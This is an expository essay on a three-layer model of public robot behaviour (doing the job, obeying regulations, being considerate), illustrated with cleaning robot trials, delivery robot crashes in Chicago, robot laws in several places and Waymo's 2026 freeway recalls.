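# Three layers of behaviour for robots in public: doing the job, obeying the rules and being considerate

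## The three-layer model and its origin

A public robot is a machine that senses, decides and acts by itself in a space open to people who did not choose to deal with it. Examples include delivery robots, which are small wheeled machines that carry goods along pavements, often with a human supervising remotely; cleaning machines in shopping centres and airports; and robotaxis, which are driverless cars that carry paying passengers. A vacuum cleaner at home is not a public robot, because its owner bought it and can switch it off or send it back. A pedestrian who meets a delivery robot on a narrow pavement has no contract with anybody and may not know who operates it.

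The rules for a robot depend on where it is. In *Make Room for Robots*, Moe and Andrews (2026) count at least four kinds of space in a single city block: private interiors, semipublic spaces, public rights-of-way such as streets and pavements, and the air above. Authorities govern each differently, and a robot may cross several on an ordinary errand.

The law is only one source of demands, though. Suppose a robot cleans a footpath for a town council. The council wants a clean path. Local regulations limit where and when the robot may work. A woman walking her dog wants to get past without stepping into the flower bed. If the robot leaves litter behind, the council can complain to the manufacturer. If it works at a forbidden hour, somebody may have to pay a fine. If it forces the woman into the flower bed, quite possibly nothing happens except that she dislikes the robot. A robot can be physically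 well engineered and still fail to meet this last kind of demand. The cleaning robots in *Walking with Robots* (2026), a video study of transit spaces, were proficient at avoiding collisions but still fitted in badly among the travellers.

### Where the model comes from

Seng Loke, a computer scientist at Deakin University in Australia, proposed sorting these demands into three layers. His field includes the Internet of Things, which connects everyday objects that have sensors and processors, and he treats robots as closely related to these objects. His term "robotic things" covers delivery robots and self-driving cars, as well as park benches, street lights and sculptures that can sense and act.

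The model goes back to a ten-page paper, *Are We Ready for the Internet of Robotic Things in Public Spaces?* The computer science bibliography dblp lists it in the proceedings of CLaw, a workshop on legal and technical issues in computing. The workshop met in Singapore in October 2018 as part of UbiComp (2018), a conference on computers embedded in everyday surroundings. CLaw's call for papers (2018) invited "thought pieces to stimulate debate" and told technical authors that they did not need a finished and evaluated system.

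Two short papers from the following year set out the model. *Towards Robotic Things in Society* (Loke, 2019) credits the 2018 paper for the layers and covers them in three paragraphs and a diagram, as one of five themes. *Robot-Friendly Cities* (Loke, 2019) gives them two paragraphs. Both are vision papers, for which Loke built no robot and collected no data. He describes the purpose of *Towards Robotic Things in Society* as identifying issues and starting a discussion. In their book *The Automated City*, Loke and Rakotonirainy (2021) likewise call themselves largely "problem identifiers". The model is therefore a proposal about how to sort requirements, and it would be a mistake to cite it as a finding. It is fair to judge it by whether it sorts real cases usefully.

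### The path cleaner, the wall and the car

Loke's main example is the council's path cleaner. It should clean the path properly, which is a matter of functional correctness, meaning that the robot achieves the purpose for which people built and deployed it. It should also stay on public paths and off those on private property, and Loke adds in *Robot-Friendly Cities* that it should keep to certain hours. These requirements fall under regulation-governed conduct, which means following the laws, permits and official instructions that apply where the robot works.

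Then somebody walks by, and the robot "politely" stops to give way. The quotation marks are Loke's, and they are sensible, because the robot only has to do what a considerate human cleaner would do and needs no manners in any inner sense. Stopping is prosocial conduct, meaning behaviour that takes account of the interests of others nearby beyond what the job and the law require.

A robot can fail on any one of these counts and do well on the others. A cleaning robot with worn brushes might keep to its permitted hours and stop for everyone but leave the path filthy. Another might clean the path well but start two hours too early. A third might clean well, at the right time and in the right place, but drive straight at people until they jump onto the grass. The best practical reason for keeping separate lists is that a council that tested only the quality of the cleaning would miss both the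 early start and the frightened pedestrians.

The top layer benefits other robots as well as the people nearby. Loke wants the cleaner to stop for both, and later argued in *Designed to Cooperate* (Loke, 2021) that machines sharing public space should try cooperating with each other first.

The model also applies to robots without wheels. Loke imagines a talking wall that lights up and announces advertisements as people pass. For the wall, functional correctness means playing the right advertisements as programmed. Regulations might cover the form of the announcements (several languages, for instance) and how often the wall may make them. Ideally, the wall would also detect nearby conversations and lower its volume.

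The wall is a more awkward case than the cleaner because its job is to get the attention of people who may not want to give it. A cleaner that stops for a pedestrian loses a few seconds that it can make up later, while a wall that turns itself down gives the advertiser less than it paid for. Being considerate therefore interferes with the wall's purpose much more than with the cleaner's, which the list of layers alone does not show.

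The stakes are higher for self-driving cars. Loke says the car should take its passengers to the right place, follow the regulations, and also drive safely, with respect for passengers and other drivers. This excludes driving unsafely "even if within legal limits". For example, a car that passes a row of parked vans at exactly the speed limit while children play between them may arrive on time without committing a speeding offence, but it is still driving unsafely.

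In this example, Loke surprisingly puts the safety issues that the law doesn't cover under good behaviour, along with stopping politely on a footpath. Many people would list safety first, and perhaps give it its own layer. Some of the safety issues Loke puts under good behaviour may belong with the law, because many traffic codes forbid careless driving in general terms as well as setting limits.

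Another of Loke's scenes tests the model with a shopper who walks through the city accompanied by an entourage of robots carrying the bags and a drone filming the trip. He asks whether the public would accept this, and whether the owner should have to register the robots and buy permits for them, much as drivers pay road tax. He wants such robots to move considerately among the commercial delivery robots on the same walkway. Each robot might carry its bag properly, hold its permit and stop for pedestrians, yet a dozen of them could still block the pavement, a problem that checking each robot separately would miss. Loke suggests two possible regulations to address this, a registration charge that deters large entourages or a legal cap on their size.

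### Two descriptions of the top layer

The 2019 papers agree on the job and the regulations but differ on the third layer. *Towards Robotic Things in Society* calls it "good or pro-social behaviour", while *Robot-Friendly Cities* describes it as behaving according to "societal norms and conventions". Loke does not comment on the change, which is hard to notice in the path cleaner example because stopping for a pedestrian is both kind and expected.

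A social norm is a shared, unwritten expectation about how to behave, which people uphold through approval and disapproval rather than law. Roboticists were already programming such norms before Loke wrote. *The rise of respectful robots*, a 2017 Science News article, describes a knee-high robot that moves through foot traffic by keeping right, passing on the left and respecting people's personal space. Keeping right is useful only because other people do the same, and it would be a nuisance where everyone keeps left, so there is nothing especially kind about it. Respecting personal space is closer to consideration, though how much space people want surely varies too.

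Following a norm can also be unkind. If commuters on a crowded platform habitually push past anyone slow, a robot that copies them follows the local norm but leaves the man with the walking stick worse off. Some kind acts are also unusual. Suppose the path cleaner comes across a cyclist looking for her keys after dark and stops for a minute to light the ground with its lamp. Nobody expects this of a cleaning machine, and nobody would have disapproved if it had driven on, so no norm covers it. Stopping still helps her, and it costs the council next to nothing.

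A designer can learn the norms of a place by watching what people there do and what they object to, but to learn what is considerate, she has to ask whose interests the robot affects and how badly. Norms also apply to pedestrians. Loke suggests that people might owe robots some politeness, or at least should not take advantage of them. Because norms vary between cities, he imagines robots downloading local rules of behaviour as they move between areas.

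Loke sees a difficulty in having a robot greet everyone in a culturally appropriate way. The robot first has to work out each person's cultural background, which he notes suggests technology that can tell races or cultures apart. Many people would find being sorted like that more offensive than a clumsy greeting. "Pro-social" therefore seems the better label, since it describes the layer's purpose. Norms still matter under that label because they are usually good evidence of what the people nearby want.

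### What "layer" means

Loke describes the layers as a stack, with function at the bottom and good behaviour at the top, but it is less obvious what readers should learn from this arrangement.

On the most modest reading, the layers are a way of grouping the requirements on a robot so that none is overlooked. They can also be read as an order of construction, in which engineers would get the brushes working, then add a map of public paths and a clock, and then make the robot stop for people.

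Software engineers often use the word "layer" in a similar sense. Loke, Abkenar and Fernando, in *Towards an Edge-Cloud Platform for Multirobot-Multihuman Cooperation in Urban IoT Ecosystems*, describe a three-layer program that works out what a group of people is doing. The bottom layer collects sensor data from mobile devices. The middle layer uses the data to recognise each person's activity, and the top layer applies rules to those results to infer the group's activity. Both upper layers depend on the sensor data.

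The layers of behaviour do not depend on each other in that way. A cleaning robot with a broken brush can still stop for pedestrians. Building the layers in sequence would also be a bad plan, because managers tend to cut whatever comes last when money runs short, and few people would want a robotaxi tested on the road before it could brake for a child.

The most consequential way to read the layers is as a ranking of importance, but the image of a stack does not show which end ranks highest. The bottom layer might matter most because it is the foundation, or the top layer might because it is the highest standard.

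In *Towards Robotic Things in Society*, Loke uses the verb "categorize" to describe dividing the required behaviours into layers, which supports reading the layers as a way of sorting them. In *Robot-Friendly Cities*, Loke acknowledges that the layers are inter-related, which critics of the division can build on, and says only that it is "convenient to think of each layer separately". A layer is therefore one of three groups of requirements for a public robot's behaviour, and the word alone implies no order of importance.

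Two of Loke's remarks hint at a ranking of the layers. Loke writes that regulations "might constrain operations", which suggests that the job gives way to the law. Loke also writes that society would expect the cleaning robot to avoid people "even at the cost of slowing down its operation slightly", or to stop for them. Outside a railway station at rush hour, the slowdown would be more than slight, because a robot that stopped for every passer-by would get almost no cleaning done. Loke gives no figure or principle for when the robot may carry on.

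The model names law and consideration as separate demands but has no rule, not even an implied one, for choosing between them when they conflict. Suppose a cleaning robot is on a narrow path, someone in a wheelchair is coming the other way, and the robot can make room only by rolling onto a private driveway where it has no permission to be. Consideration requires the robot to move, but the regulations require it to stay on the path.

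Loke also considered much graver choices. His *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things* (Loke, 2019), a far longer review of machine ethics, is dated the same day in October 2019 as *Towards Robotic Things in Society*. In it, he imagines a self-driving car in a busy part of a city, carrying a passenger who has just had a heart attack. The car is told to speed up, which would put pedestrians and other road users at greater risk. Loke points out that a connected car could report the emergency and have traffic managers clear a path, so it might not need to take the risk. Someone must still decide in advance what the car will do if nobody can clear the path in time, and Loke leaves that question open.

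## Functional correctness: doing the job the robot was built for

The council's path cleaner is functionally correct if it achieves its purpose, which is a clean path. Computer scientists usually use "correct" more narrowly, to mean that a program behaves according to a specification somebody wrote beforehand.

Loke uses both ideas without separating them. His bottom layer is correct functioning "according to its purpose", but his talking wall only has to play the right advertisements "as programmed". When the specification is poor, a robot can meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose the council's contract requires the robot to drive over every metre of path once a day. A robot with its brushes stuck in the raised position could do that and leave all the litter where it was. Another robot might skip a stretch of wet concrete, which breaks the contract but is exactly what the council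 would want. Judging by purpose gives the right answer in both cases. However, a purpose is harder to test, because an inspector can tick off the clauses of a contract but may have to argue about what the council wanted.

ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), an international standard for the quality of software and computer products, defines functional correctness as the capability to "provide accurate results". This is only one part of functional suitability. A product is functionally suitable if its functions meet the "stated and implied needs" of its intended users, which also means covering all their tasks and sparing them unnecessary steps. Loke's bottom layer corresponds to functional suitability as a whole. A litter robot that recognised every bottle cap but could not pick one up would give accurate results without meeting its users' needs.

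The standard lists efficiency separately and defines it as keeping within set limits of time and resources. A robot that takes four hours to sweep a path a person could sweep in one is inefficient, but the path does get clean. If people drop litter faster than the robot collects it, however, the path is never clean, and the robot is too slow to do its job. Safety is also separate, and the 2023 edition added it to the main characteristics.

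Correctness can't mean perfection either. A proof that a sorting program is correct covers every possible input, and nobody can prove that much about a robot that has to recognise cigarette butts in wet grass. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059* summarises a companion standard for AI systems, which modifies the definition because such systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances". For a public robot, correctness is therefore a matter of how often it does the job, and in what conditions.

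### Functional and non-functional requirements

Engineers also divide requirements into functional ones, which describe what a system has to do, and non-functional ones, which describe how, or how well, it has to do it. "Pick up cigarette butts" is functional, while "run for six hours on one charge" is non-functional. These categories don't fully match Loke's layers, so we can't simply class the job as functional and law and consideration as non-functional.

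The job layer shouldn't be equated with functional requirements, because engineers classify requirements by the kind of property they describe, while the layers are based on the reason for having them. Stopping for a pedestrian and staying off a private driveway are both functional requirements, since they are things the robot does, but neither is the path cleaner's job. The six-hour battery is a non-functional requirement, yet it belongs with the job because the council wants the whole path cleaned.

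The engineer's distinction between functional and non-functional requirements is unreliable in any case. In *Are "Non-functional" Requirements really Non-functional?*, Eckhardt, Vogelsang and Méndez Fernández (2016) examined 530 requirements from 11 industrial specifications that companies had labelled as non-functional or as matters of quality. They found that 75% described what the system does, such as reacting to an input within a set time. The rest described how the system is built, such as which programming language it uses. Two of the researchers classified the requirements, and the specifications came from fields such as finance and railways, so the exact figure may not apply to robots.

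The practical worry probably does carry over. Eckhardt and colleagues cite interview studies in which developers described non-functional requirements vaguely, often put no numbers on them and sometimes ignored them. A manufacturer who classes "be considerate to pedestrians" as a non-functional requirement may well treat it the same way, whereas an engineer can build and test "stop when someone comes within a metre and a half".

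What counts as the job also varies between robots. *Systematic analysis of requirements for socially acceptable service robots* (Ruo, Arreghini and colleagues, 2024) lists greeting the visitor as a functional requirement for a robot receptionist. Greeting people is part of a receptionist's job, but for a robot that cleans paths it would only be a courtesy.

### Two cleaning robots on trial

*Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) evaluated three robots in Germany between 2023 and 2025, first under controlled conditions and then in public. A panel of roboticists, psychologists, safety experts and business economists assessed the robots on task fulfilment, interaction quality, safety and economic viability. Task fulfilment is roughly the same as functional correctness, except that it also includes speed.

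One of the robots, about waist-high, collects small litter from lawns, stopping to suck up each cigarette butt or bottle cap it finds. The panel agreed to measure how reliably the robot detected litter and told it apart from other objects, and how much ground it cleaned per hour, adjusted for how well it cleaned. In May 2025, in front of the Glyptothek museum in Munich, panel members scattered a known number of butts and caps, let the robot run and counted what it missed. On the grass, it picked up 16 of 23 items in 41 minutes. On a patch of gravel, with nobody in its way, it picked up all 15 items in five and a half minutes.

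Some of the caps on the grass had sunk into the turf, and the robot failed at its job there because its suction could not lift them. But most of the misses happened because the robot steered around people and never reached the litter near them, so its considerate behaviour lowered the amount of litter it collected. A count of hits and misses does not distinguish between these causes, so somebody has to record the reason for each miss.

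The project's internal report on the same 41 minutes gave a much higher number, 219 items. The robot's log included everything it had collected from a lawn that was already littered, and its software had also mistaken things like rotten leaves for cigarette butts, so a council that paid by the item would be paying for some leaves. The larger figure gives some idea of how much work the lawn involved, but it can't be used to work out what share of the litter the robot left behind, because nobody had counted the litter that was there to begin with.

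Another of the robots sweeps an underpass at Ulm's main station. In November 2024, in a closed-off section, it removed all ten coffee spills and nine of ten pieces of paper, a score of 95%, at 13.5 square metres a minute. In June 2025, in the working underpass, it avoided the people, luggage and bins in its path and coped with paper, broken glass and the smaller paper cups, but it only spread the coffee around. Its speed still rose to 14.5 square metres a minute. For this test, the panel divided the area by the time, so floor smeared with coffee counted as cleaned. This is a good reason to keep efficiency separate from correctness.

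These samples are tiny, with one sweep per test in Ulm and two runs per test of the litter robot. They are weak evidence of how good either machine is, and more useful for testing the measures themselves.

Memmesheimer and colleagues want a robot to perform well on several dimensions at once, including safety and the quality of its encounters with people. They wanted the litter robot to disturb the park's other uses, such as sport and recreation, as little as possible. In the underpass, the sweeper leaves a gap of only about 60 centimetres between itself and the wall when it turns on the spot at the end of each lane. They planned to use video to measure how much longer than normal people took to cross, and how long any conflict over space lasted. They learned relatively little about passers-by, because panel members rather than passers-by filled in the questionnaires, and many pedestrians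 in Ulm kept away from the robot, partly because of the markings around its work area.

It makes sense to assess more than the cleaning, because a litter count would not show the small frustrations that robots caused airport passengers in *Walking with Robots*. Combining everything into one total is less sensible, because a robot that frightened people could make up for it by sweeping fast. Memmesheimer and colleagues keep the four headings separate and insist that good results elsewhere cannot offset poor safety. Under remote control, their litter robot drove faster than it did by itself and exceeded the acceptable impact force, though it might still collect litter well at that speed.

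### The Chicago bus shelters

Two delivery robots from different companies crashed into bus shelters in Chicago in March 2026. A Serve Robotics robot drove through a glass panel on 22 March (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1567*, 2026). Two days later, a Coco Robotics robot broke another shelter, reportedly while making a delivery (Popular Science). Neither crash injured anyone.

The Coco robot that hit the bus shelter presumably never finished its delivery, since the company told reporters that its team had retrieved it, according to Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*. If it had gone on to reach the customer with the food intact, it would have done its job, and the damage would count as a failure of safety and quite possibly of law. Saying that the robot did its job would not be praise, and would leave open whether it should be on the pavement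 at all.

Avoiding obstacles is also part of the job, since a robot that can't detect glass will sooner or later fail to arrive. The robot uses the same sensors to get food to the customer and to avoid hitting someone waiting for a bus, so one fault can cause failures in more than one layer.

The companies' explanations complicate the verdict. In GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026), Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, says that three sensors failed at the same time. Coco's Carl Hansen says that dull light made the glass hard to detect, but also that a remote operator chose to steer around a post and through the shelter. He says it "was not a sensor malfunction". If so, the machine may have done just what its operator told it to. But the job belongs to the whole delivery service, including the operator, and the service failed. The remedies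 match the explanations. Serve changed its software to slow the robots down near shelters, while Coco gave its operators more training and told them never to drive through a shelter, however clear the way looks.

Both companies also pointed to their records. Coco cited more than a million miles without a similar collision. CBS News' *Delivery robot goes viral after crashing into West Town bus shelter* reports that Serve claimed hundreds of thousands of deliveries without a serious incident, although Government Technology mentions a resident who said he needed stitches after tripping over one of its robots. Even if accurate, these figures mainly support the claim that the robots usually do their job. They are less reassuring about safety, because a refund can make up for a lost meal but not for an injury to someone sitting in a bus shelter.

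### A robot that needs constant rescue

A cleaning robot may leave a station hall spotless but get stuck on cables and luggage straps so often that somebody has to free it every few minutes. Whether it is doing its job depends on what the station bought it for. If the station wanted only a clean hall, the robot and the staff achieve that together, though it takes a lot of staff time, but the robot is failing if it was meant to free the staff for other work. Most buyers surely want to save staff time too, even if the contract mentions only floors. The "implied needs" in the ISO/IEC standard should cover this kind of expectation.

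A rough test is to compare staff time with and without the robot. If a cleaner could sweep the hall in 40 minutes and an attendant spends 50 minutes rescuing the robot, the station would be better off having the cleaner do it.

Planned help is different. Serve and Coco employ remote operators who watch the robots and can step in. It would be odd to call a delivery a failure because an operator helped the robot past one awkward junction. But someone still has to count the interventions, because the customer sees only the food arriving and cannot tell a robot that needs help once a week from one that needs it on every street.

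### Whose purpose counts?

A delivery robot serves several parties with different aims. The customer wants hot food and the operator wants a profitable business, but it is less clear what the city wants. After the crashes, Chicago's mayor, Brandon Johnson, said that the pilot programme, which lapses in May 2027 unless the City Council acts, was "serving its purpose" by letting the city see what works and what needs improving. On that view, even a crash can be part of a successful trial. Government Technology also reports that Alderman Daniel La Spata wanted to know what the city and its residents gain. Kashani's answer, in the GRASP Lab article, is that every robot trip replaces a car trip. If the city admitted the robots for that reason, a robot that only replaced couriers on foot would fail at the city's job, even if it did the operator's job by delivering every meal on time.

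A requirement can belong to different layers depending on what the robot is for. ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) describes how several Coco robots blocked a Chicago pavement at the end of August 2026 after a "deployment error" made them all reroute at once. The company apologised and said that it took "considerate operation" seriously, which treats keeping the pavement clear as a matter of consideration. If a city had brought in the robots to relieve crowded streets, the blockage would be a failure to do their job. If a permit forbade blocking the pavement, it would also be a breach of regulation.

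Politeness can also be part of the job for some robots, though not for the sweeper in Ulm. The third robot that Memmesheimer and colleagues evaluated was a Pepper, a humanoid that recommended books in Duisburg's public library. The introduction and the farewell each made up 10% of its task score, so when the robot failed to say goodbye, it lost marks for the job itself.

Pepper is also a reason to consider both what people deployed a robot to do and the "primary purpose for which a robot was built", as Loke puts it in *Robot-Friendly Cities*. Elsewhere he mentions Peppers in Japanese shops, where recommending library books is presumably not part of the job.

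Whoever deploys the robot should probably define its job, and write it down before anyone starts measuring. If everybody's purposes counted, the job would include the other two layers, because residents want a clear pavement and the council wants lawful conduct. The German teams let deployers take the lead in roughly this way, with each robot's deployers proposing measures that the panel then helped to revise. The ISO/IEC standard makes a similar distinction, since it includes the public among a product's stakeholders but ties functional suitability to the needs of intended users.

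The drawback is that an operator can define the job in a conveniently narrow way and then do it perfectly. A council that runs its own litter robot can define the job broadly, so that a spotless lawn doesn't count as success if people are afraid to sit on it. A city that lets a private company use its pavements can't define the company's job, so it has to write its requirements into a permit.

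## Regulation-governed conduct: the rules that bind a robot in public

The rules behind regulation-governed conduct come from laws and official instructions as well as permits. An instruction can be as brief as a police officer's raised hand. A robotaxi must follow far more rules than Loke's path cleaner. California's regulations on deploying driverless cars run to 38 pages, and the cars must also obey the ordinary traffic code.

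These rules legally bind the company, because nobody can fine a robot or take it to court. But many of them describe what the robot has to do, so we can still ask whether it followed them. They cover four matters: whether the robot may be there; where, when and how fast it may move, and how much it may weigh; how it must behave around people; and how its operator must identify it, report on it and make it follow officials' instructions.

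### Permission to be there

Unlike a pedestrian, a robot often needs permission to use a pavement. On the roads, the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* forbids a manufacturer to deploy a driverless car until the department has approved its application. For an ordinary car, the manufacturer must first complete 50,000 miles of autonomous testing on public roads. For a heavy lorry, it needs 500,000 miles with a driver on board and another 500,000 without one. It must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough.

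Belgium's rules were stricter at first, since its road code required every moving vehicle to have a driver. A 2018 decree lets the minister for road traffic exempt pilot projects for a limited time, according to van der Schoor, El Miri and colleagues (2025) in *Responsible Service Robots*. They complain that permission to test and operate robots too often depends on individual decisions, which makes the process slow and the outcome uncertain.

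Since April 2023, Japan's Road Traffic Act has required operators of delivery robots to notify the prefecture's public safety commission in advance instead of applying for a permit. Toronto banned delivery robots from its pavements and bike lanes in 2021, so a robot using them would break the law even if it drove flawlessly and stopped for everybody.

### Limits on place, time, speed and weight

Laws on delivery robots usually set numerical limits, which vary widely. The table gives the limits as the legislatures first passed them. The American weight limits exclude cargo.

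| Law | Weight or size limit | Top speed on pavements |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia, 2017 | 50 lb (23 kg) | 10 mph (16 km/h) |
| Washington State, 2019 | 120 lb (54 kg) | 6 mph (10 km/h) |
| Pennsylvania, 2020 | 550 lb (249 kg) | 12 mph (19 km/h) |
| Japan, in force 2023 | 120 cm long, 70 cm wide, 120 cm high | 6 km/h (3.7 mph) |

The legislators clearly had different machines in mind. Virginia's limit suits a picnic cooler on wheels, while an empty robot in Pennsylvania may weigh as much as three adults. A moving robot's energy rises with its weight and with the square of its speed, so at the legal maximum the Pennsylvania robot would have about 18 times the energy of the Washington one. Japan's speed limit is a brisk walking pace, the same as for powered wheelchairs.

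California lets the manufacturer of a driverless car propose many of the limits on the car. The manufacturer describes the car's operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and other conditions in which it can drive itself, and certifies that it cannot drive itself outside them. Once the DMV has approved the application, the company needs an amended permit to add a new area or type of road, change the hours, or raise the top speed by more than 15 mph. The engineering limits therefore become legal ones, and a car that leaves its approved area breaks the conditions of its permit even if it drives well there.

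### Duties towards others

Section 316.2071 of Florida's statutes gives a delivery robot the rights and duties of a pedestrian, except that it must yield to human pedestrians on pavements and crossings and must not "unreasonably interfere" with them or with traffic. Japan's Road Traffic Act also requires delivery robots to give way to pedestrians.

In these places, a delivery robot that stops to let someone pass is obeying the law, while the same stop is only considerate where no such law exists. Loke's standard example of good behaviour can therefore move from the top layer to the middle one when the robot crosses a border, even though its software and the pedestrian's interests stay the same. This isn't necessarily a fault in the model, since prosocial conduct covers what people are owed beyond the law and the law varies, but designers can't sort behaviours into layers once and reuse the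 list in every city.

Robotaxis must follow the rules that apply to human drivers. In California, the manufacturer must certify that its system complies with the state's Vehicle Code and local ordinances, except when breaking a rule is necessary for safety.

### Identification, reporting and obedience

Florida requires each delivery robot to carry a plate or marker with a unique number and the operator's name and contact details, so a pedestrian who trips over one can find out whose it is.

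California's requirements for robotaxis are much more elaborate. Each car must have a recorder that stores at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, and the company must keep the data for three years. The company must also report collisions and, every quarter, the miles its cars drove and each time one became immobilised. Since July 2026, it has also had to run an emergency telephone line that its staff answer within 30 seconds. The staff must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs.

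An inspector on the street could check whether a robot keeps to the speed limit, but not whether its operator has filed the quarterly report. For duties like reporting, the operator's records matter more than the robot's behaviour, and the robot mainly has to produce accurate data.

The duty to obey officials matters most in an emergency. In a letter, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) described "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. Robotaxis had driven into emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters.

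### Pavement robots in Chicago and Britain

Chicago's pilot covers two companies and is due to expire in May 2027. Coco received its licence in November 2024 and Serve launched in September 2025, according to CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*. The city's business and consumer protection department and its transport department jointly manage the terms. The companies must report injuries involving their robots. They say the robots go no faster than 5 mph and slow down near pedestrians.

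The transport department said it wanted to find out whether robots could safely replace vehicle trips "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users". This is a demanding test, because a robot can keep to its speed limit and report every injury but still inconvenience people. More than 800 residents have signed a petition to pause the pilot. They most often complain of obstruction, describing robots that stop in the middle of a pavement or crossing. The signatories aren't a representative sample, but their complaints come from 30 zip codes, so one badly chosen street can't explain them all.

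A reporting duty should alert the city to injuries like that of the resident who needed stitches. It helps residents more if the city publishes what it learns. The petitioners want the city to publish safety and accessibility data, followed by a public hearing.

The legal position in Britain is less clear. Delivery robots already run in Leeds, Milton Keynes, Cambridge and at least four other places, according to Business Matters' *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026). Living Streets, a pedestrian charity that wants the robots banned, says that no laws govern their use. But Simon Lightwood, a minister at the Department for Transport, said in a written parliamentary answer on 7 July 2026 that the existing robots operate "in partnership with the relevant local authority".

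Both statements can be true, because a council can cooperate with a robot company even if no statute deals with robots. Section 72 of the Highway Act 1835 may also apply. It forbids people in England and Wales to drive a "carriage of any description" on a footpath beside a road. It is unclear whether a delivery robot is a carriage, or who drives it when it steers itself.

Lightwood said that the government would use powers in the Regulating for Growth Bill to make new trials easier and create "a clear, lawful route to market". Local leaders would decide whether to hold a trial and shape how it ran. On 15 July he added that no permanent regulations would come into force without detailed public consultation, and that the trials would examine the effect on pedestrians, particularly the most vulnerable. In October, the bill was still due to go through Parliament, but companies were going ahead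 without it. Deliveroo was about to start robot deliveries in Canary Wharf in London, with four more places to follow, all in areas where councils allow the robots.

Britain is writing its terms after the robots have arrived, unlike Chicago, which wrote them first. This gives British ministers several years of experience to learn from, but in the meantime a pedestrian who objects can cite permit conditions only if the council has negotiated some.

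### Waymo's closed lanes and hand signals

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had trouble with freeway construction zones well before November 2026. The Washington Times (2026) reports that its cars drove past ramp closure signs and into construction zones six times in April in the Phoenix area. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a lane. Waymo responded in June by recalling 3,871 vehicles. A robotaxi recall generally means that the company changes the software, without having to bring the cars in.

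NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted, gives two possible causes. A car might fail to recognise the construction zone, or it might wrongly give priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Better cameras might help with the first problem but not the second, because the car could detect the cones and still drive past them to avoid another hazard.

The later recall documents list eight more incursions between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo updated its software on 6 November to keep cars away from closed lanes, but three days later three more cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates an incursion by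 three cars on Highway 101 to 5 November. Either these were two separate incidents or one of the dates is wrong.

Around the same time, a Waymo car on Highway 280 tried to pass California Highway Patrol officers during a traffic break. In a traffic break, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, a patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes to slow the traffic behind it and keep the road clear when there is work or an accident ahead. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past, but the police blocked it.

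The DMV restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November and barred its cars from every freeway in California. It announced the decision on 17 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped driving on freeways in the rest of the country too. It had offered freeway trips in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

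On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy at the end of the month. The other concerns junctions where police or other officials direct traffic by hand. The cars stopped when an officer signalled but did not always stay stopped. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November, before filing the recall.

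A similar fault had appeared with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a bus with flashing red lights, as the law requires, but drove on before the lights went out. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, wrote to Waymo about 19 documented incidents in which its cars had passed stopped school buses in violation of Texas and Austin law. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's fix had worked, since most of the violations came after the company said it had installed the fix.

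Waymo says that the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and that its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Both statements may well be true, but they don't address the DMV's complaint. The department was worried about construction workers, who stand in a closed lane because they expect no traffic in it. Eleven incursions without an injury is a small sample for judging whether they are safe. A good overall crash record is also weak evidence that a car obeys a particular rule.

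### Who answers when nobody is driving

Traffic law mostly assumes that each vehicle has a driver, who gets the ticket. Until July 2026, driverless cars in California broke traffic rules without penalty because officers had nobody to cite (Miami Herald, 2026).

California's Assembly Bill 1777 created the "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752* allows a police officer who sees an alleged violation to issue a notice that identifies it and gives the date, time, place and licence plate. Under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the notice goes to the manufacturer. If the officer has stopped the car, the officer leaves the notice with the registration and insurance papers. The manufacturer must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the car was dangerous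 and marked the notice for priority review.

Unlike a ticket, the notice carries no fine under the DMV's rules. It also creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer may contest it, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*. But the DMV can act on the information by demanding sensor data and video. It can also restrict the number of cars, the hours, the area or the types of road, or require a human test driver on board. In serious cases it can suspend or revoke the permit.

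This arrangement arguably suits robotaxis better than fines would. A fine that hurts a commuter would be trivial to Alphabet, whereas losing the freeways affects the whole business. Police also can't infer much about other drivers from one person's mistake, while a fault in Waymo's software may be present in thousands of cars. But much depends on how willing the DMV is to act. Its rules allow it to suspend vehicles immediately if their driving software is under an open federal recall. The closed-lane recall seems to qualify, but the DMV has restricted only freeway driving, where the problem was. A company can ask for a hearing on an immediate restriction, which stays in force in the meantime. The DMV must lift the restriction once the company has shown that it has corrected the problem.

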